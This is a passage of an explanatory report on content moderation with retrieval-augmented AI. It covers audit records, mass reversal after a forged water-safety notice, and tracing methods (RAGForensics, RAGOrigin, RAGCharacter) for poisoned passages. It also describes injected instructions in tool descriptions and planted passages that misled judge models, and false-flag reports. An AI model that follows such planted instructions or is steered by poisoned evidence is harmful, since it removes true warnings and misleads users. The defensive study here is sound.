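The record lists the translation tool even though the model never called it, because an instruction in the tool's description could have changed the verdict. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, also save the full ranked list of search results, the complete prompt and each passage's position in that prompt. The complete prompt is worth keeping because the order of passages can affect a model's accuracy. Storing it needn't take much space, since the platform can save each policy, tool description and web page once and refer to it by its hash.

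MCP's July 2026 revision makes the host the natural place to assemble this record. Any request can now go to any copy of a server, and Siddique points out that, as a result, a whole interaction isn't visible from any single component. The revision also specifies a standard way to follow one request through several systems. The platform's own log is enough for its staff to investigate an error, but an outside auditor may want signed records like those cMCP produces.

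ROOST's *Coop 1.0* presents a free review system that sends a flagged post to a reviewer with context and records what happened. Administrators can turn on appeals and require moderators to choose a policy reason before they act. The announcement doesn't mention saving retrieved passages or tool descriptions, so a platform that uses Coop should check whether it needs to add this feature.

### Reversing linked verdicts

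At two o'clock the utility regains control of its website and reports the break-in. The platform can now use its records to find every other verdict that the false notice may have affected:

1. Staff search for the notice's hash and find 310 verdicts.
2. The hash matches only exact copies, so they also search for anything the system fetched from the utility's website during the break-in. This adds 30 verdicts, from before the attacker reworded the notice.
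3. They search for other pages that quoted the notice, including the newspaper article, and find 60 more.
4. The system runs all 400 cases again with the utility's corrected notice in place of the false one and without the pages that quoted it.
5. The verdict changes in 330 cases. In 290 of them, the platform had removed a true warning. In the other 40, it had left up a post repeating the false all-clear.

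The rerun matters because a passage can be in the context without affecting the verdict. The 70 posts whose verdicts stayed the same may have broken another rule. But people are drinking the water while the system works through the cases, so the platform should restore the removed warnings at once and sort out the exceptions afterwards.

Staff also need to correct the library of past cases. If any of the 330 wrong verdicts have entered it as examples, they could keep causing errors after the false notice is removed.

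An attacker who convinced the platform that a genuine notice was forged could also use mass reversal to overturn hundreds of correct verdicts with one message. A person should therefore confirm the break-in with the utility, using contact details the platform already holds, before anyone starts the search.

### Tracing an error to a passage

A platform often knows that a verdict was wrong but not which source caused it. *TracLLM* (2025), which presents a tracing method for long contexts, lists several ways a wrong answer can be discovered: a user reports it, a fact-checking system or an attack filter flags it, or developers find it while testing.

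Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented RAGForensics, the first system for tracing wrong answers back to poisoned passages, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The system starts with a question and the answer that a user has reported as wrong. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside any passages the model flags and searches again until it has five that are not flagged. Across three sets of questions and three attacks, it classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly.

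In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers later tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Its accuracy on two sets of questions fell to between 22% and 58%, because instructions in the planted passages also misled the model judging them.

Their newer system, RAGOrigin, scores each passage by averaging three measurements, rather than having a model judge it: how similar the passage is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how much it raises the probability of the reported answer. It then splits the passages into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. On the same two sets of questions, its accuracy was at least 97% against all nine attacks tested. Tracing one error took about two seconds on a powerful machine.

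This method always produces a high-scoring group, even when nobody has poisoned anything. The researchers therefore suggest asking the model the question again without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its training. This test correctly identified 97% of errors not caused by poisoning. It would help much less with the question about the town's water, because the model has no knowledge of this morning's tests, so an honest newspaper's mistake would look like poisoning, just as an attacker's forgery would.

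Both systems also assume that users report errors honestly. If the water were safe and someone who had posted a false warning reported its removal as a mistake, a tracing system would point to the utility's genuine notice. The system would have correctly identified the cause of the verdict, but deleting the notice would do serious harm. Zhang, Xin and colleagues call this kind of false report a false-flag attack and recommend that a person verify the result.

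Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, searches for the exact words that caused a wrong answer. It hides one passage at a time and reruns the model to see whether the wrong answer disappears. Once it finds the passage responsible, it repeats the process with sentences and then phrases. Depending on the attack, the average F1 score for the overlap between the marked and planted text was 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder set. Locating text this precisely would let a platform remove a planted sentence from a long page and keep the rest as evidence.

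RAGCharacter would need some changes to work for moderation. It normally starts when the model's answer also appears in a retrieved passage, but a news report about water is unlikely to contain the verdict "remove". The platform would have to trace the finding behind the verdict, that the water is safe, so the record should include that finding. Reruns also need the original model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses a model's internal attention weights, which outside customers of a closed model usually can't see. The accuracy figures for all three systems come from question answering, so they don't show how well tracing would work on moderation verdicts.

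### Whether reviewers catch the error

A person who reviews the resident's warning may read the same false notice and reach the same wrong conclusion. Several experiments have measured how well people catch an AI system's mistakes, but none of those described here planted false evidence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Sending those 280 sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters were also given search results and selected quotations.

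The researchers compared nine kinds of help for raters. Showing the AI's reasoning and judgment without a confidence score raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Only search results with quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied a task closer to moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group received a single AI suggestion with a short reason, another saw AI arguments for and against applying several laws, and a third had no AI help. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

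| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: none | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues: one suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues: arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The two studies used different tasks, so only rows from the same study are comparable. People took longer to decide when given arguments for and against, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when given correct advice. The arguments also didn't make their choice of penalty more proportionate. Wrong advice did the most damage when the suggested law was close to the right one, which is worrying because an attacker can choose a plausible error.

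Results from other fields are mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 items on which a model had low confidence, the kind that a platform would send to people. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but didn't raise it significantly when the model was wrong. In those cases, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which covers requests for court rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped more than its errors hurt.

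These results support hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has formed an opinion, but they probably overestimate how well reviewers would catch poisoning. In Jain and colleagues' study, the quotations came directly from real web pages and could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, whereas a forged notice makes the evidence itself misleading. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also finds that explanations focused on evidence didn't make people rely more on wrong advice, but warns that selective evidence could be very persuasive.

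A reviewer therefore needs a source of information that the model didn't use. For the town's water, the reviewer could search with a different provider or call the health authority. Rechecking the model's evidence is quicker but mainly catches errors of reasoning.

The effect of assistance also depends on experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, judgment and confidence made people less accurate. Professional moderators have even more practice, so a platform should test its review screen with its own staff and include cases with planted evidence.

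### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users a right to reasons and a way to complain. Under Article 17, companies that host users' content must generally send a user a statement of reasons when they remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. Judging by the wording, an "unconfirmed" label that doesn't affect a post's reach seems to fall outside this duty.

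The statement must identify the restriction, the law or rule it is based on, and the ways to challenge the restriction. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it must also give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and explain any use of automation. The Act requires the explanation to be as precise as reasonably possible and to let the user use the available remedies effectively.

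Article 17 doesn't expressly require platforms to disclose the external sources their AI systems used. It probably does require them to disclose a decisive fact that came from such a source. If the platform told the resident only that the warning broke a rule on false emergency claims, the resident wouldn't know what to dispute. If it said that the utility's website had reported normal tests at 10:04, the resident could answer with a laboratory report. The platform would often need to name the source for that purpose, but it probably wouldn't need to list everything the model read. These conclusions about disclosure are inferences, and the law isn't settled.

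*Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint by the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argues that users must be able to understand the key factual basis for a decision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly describes the statement of reasons as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging moderation. Neither document settles whether a platform must name a web page that its AI consulted.

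Enforcement so far offers little guidance on this point. The Commission's first fine under the Act was €120 million against X. Sekwenz and colleagues connect it with the misleading use of blue checkmarks for "verified" accounts, which is a separate issue from the evidence behind moderation verdicts. More public data is available on the decisions themselves. According to *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), platforms' statements of reasons go automatically into a public database that the Commission runs. If a statement leaves out the source, outside researchers can't use it to find other verdicts based on that source.

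Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small companies, to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay when a complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means.

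A good record makes human review much more useful. Suppose that, before the utility discovers the break-in, the resident complains and attaches a laboratory report showing bacteria. The reviewer can see from the record that the verdict depended on one notice and an article that quoted it, so there was only one source. Without the record, the reviewer might search again, find both pages and count them as two reasons to reject the complaint.

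An author may also write a complaint to manipulate a model, like the fake annotators' objections in the earlier experiment. A person should read the complaint, and any model that summarises it should have no power to change the verdict. The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones.

Article 20's duty to reverse a decision applies to the decision in the complaint. By inference, it doesn't require the platform to look for the other 289 true warnings that it removed because of the same notice. The people who posted them may never complain, so the platform's own search is their best chance of getting the posts restored.

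### How long to keep records and how much to reveal

The record that helps the resident also creates a privacy risk. It preserves a post that the author may have deleted, along with facts about the account and perhaps the names of people who reported it. A leak could expose a witness, and a government could demand the record.

Article 20 doesn't set a retention period for a model's context, but the six-month complaint period suggests a practical minimum for keeping the full record: six months, plus enough time to handle a complaint that arrives on the last day. After that, the platform could delete the post's text and the account details but keep the post number, the source addresses and hashes, the policy and model versions, and the verdict. Staff could still identify verdicts that relied on a source later found to be false, but they couldn't rerun those cases or restore the deleted text.

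Hashing the post's text instead of deleting it wouldn't make the record anonymous. Someone who suspected a person of writing a particular short message could hash that message and check whether it matched the stored hash. The platform should therefore limit who can search even the shortened records, and log each search.

Detailed explanations can also help attackers choose what evidence to plant, as in the Fact2Fiction experiment. Platforms can reasonably keep filter thresholds, source scores and full search queries private, because users can contest a verdict without them. Withholding the decisive fact and its source is harder to justify, because honest users need both to contest a verdict, even though attackers can use them too.

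Platforms should usually disclose that fact and its source, so that the resident knows which claim to answer. Keeping sources secret would protect the system only until attackers guessed which ones mattered, and anyone could guess that a verdict about drinking water depends on the water utility. When removal requires two independent verified sources, an attacker who knows the rule still has to corrupt both. If a source could face retaliation, such as an employee who gave the platform test results, the platform can describe the evidence without identifying the person. Similarly, the Act says a statement of reasons should identify the person who reported a post only "where strictly necessary".
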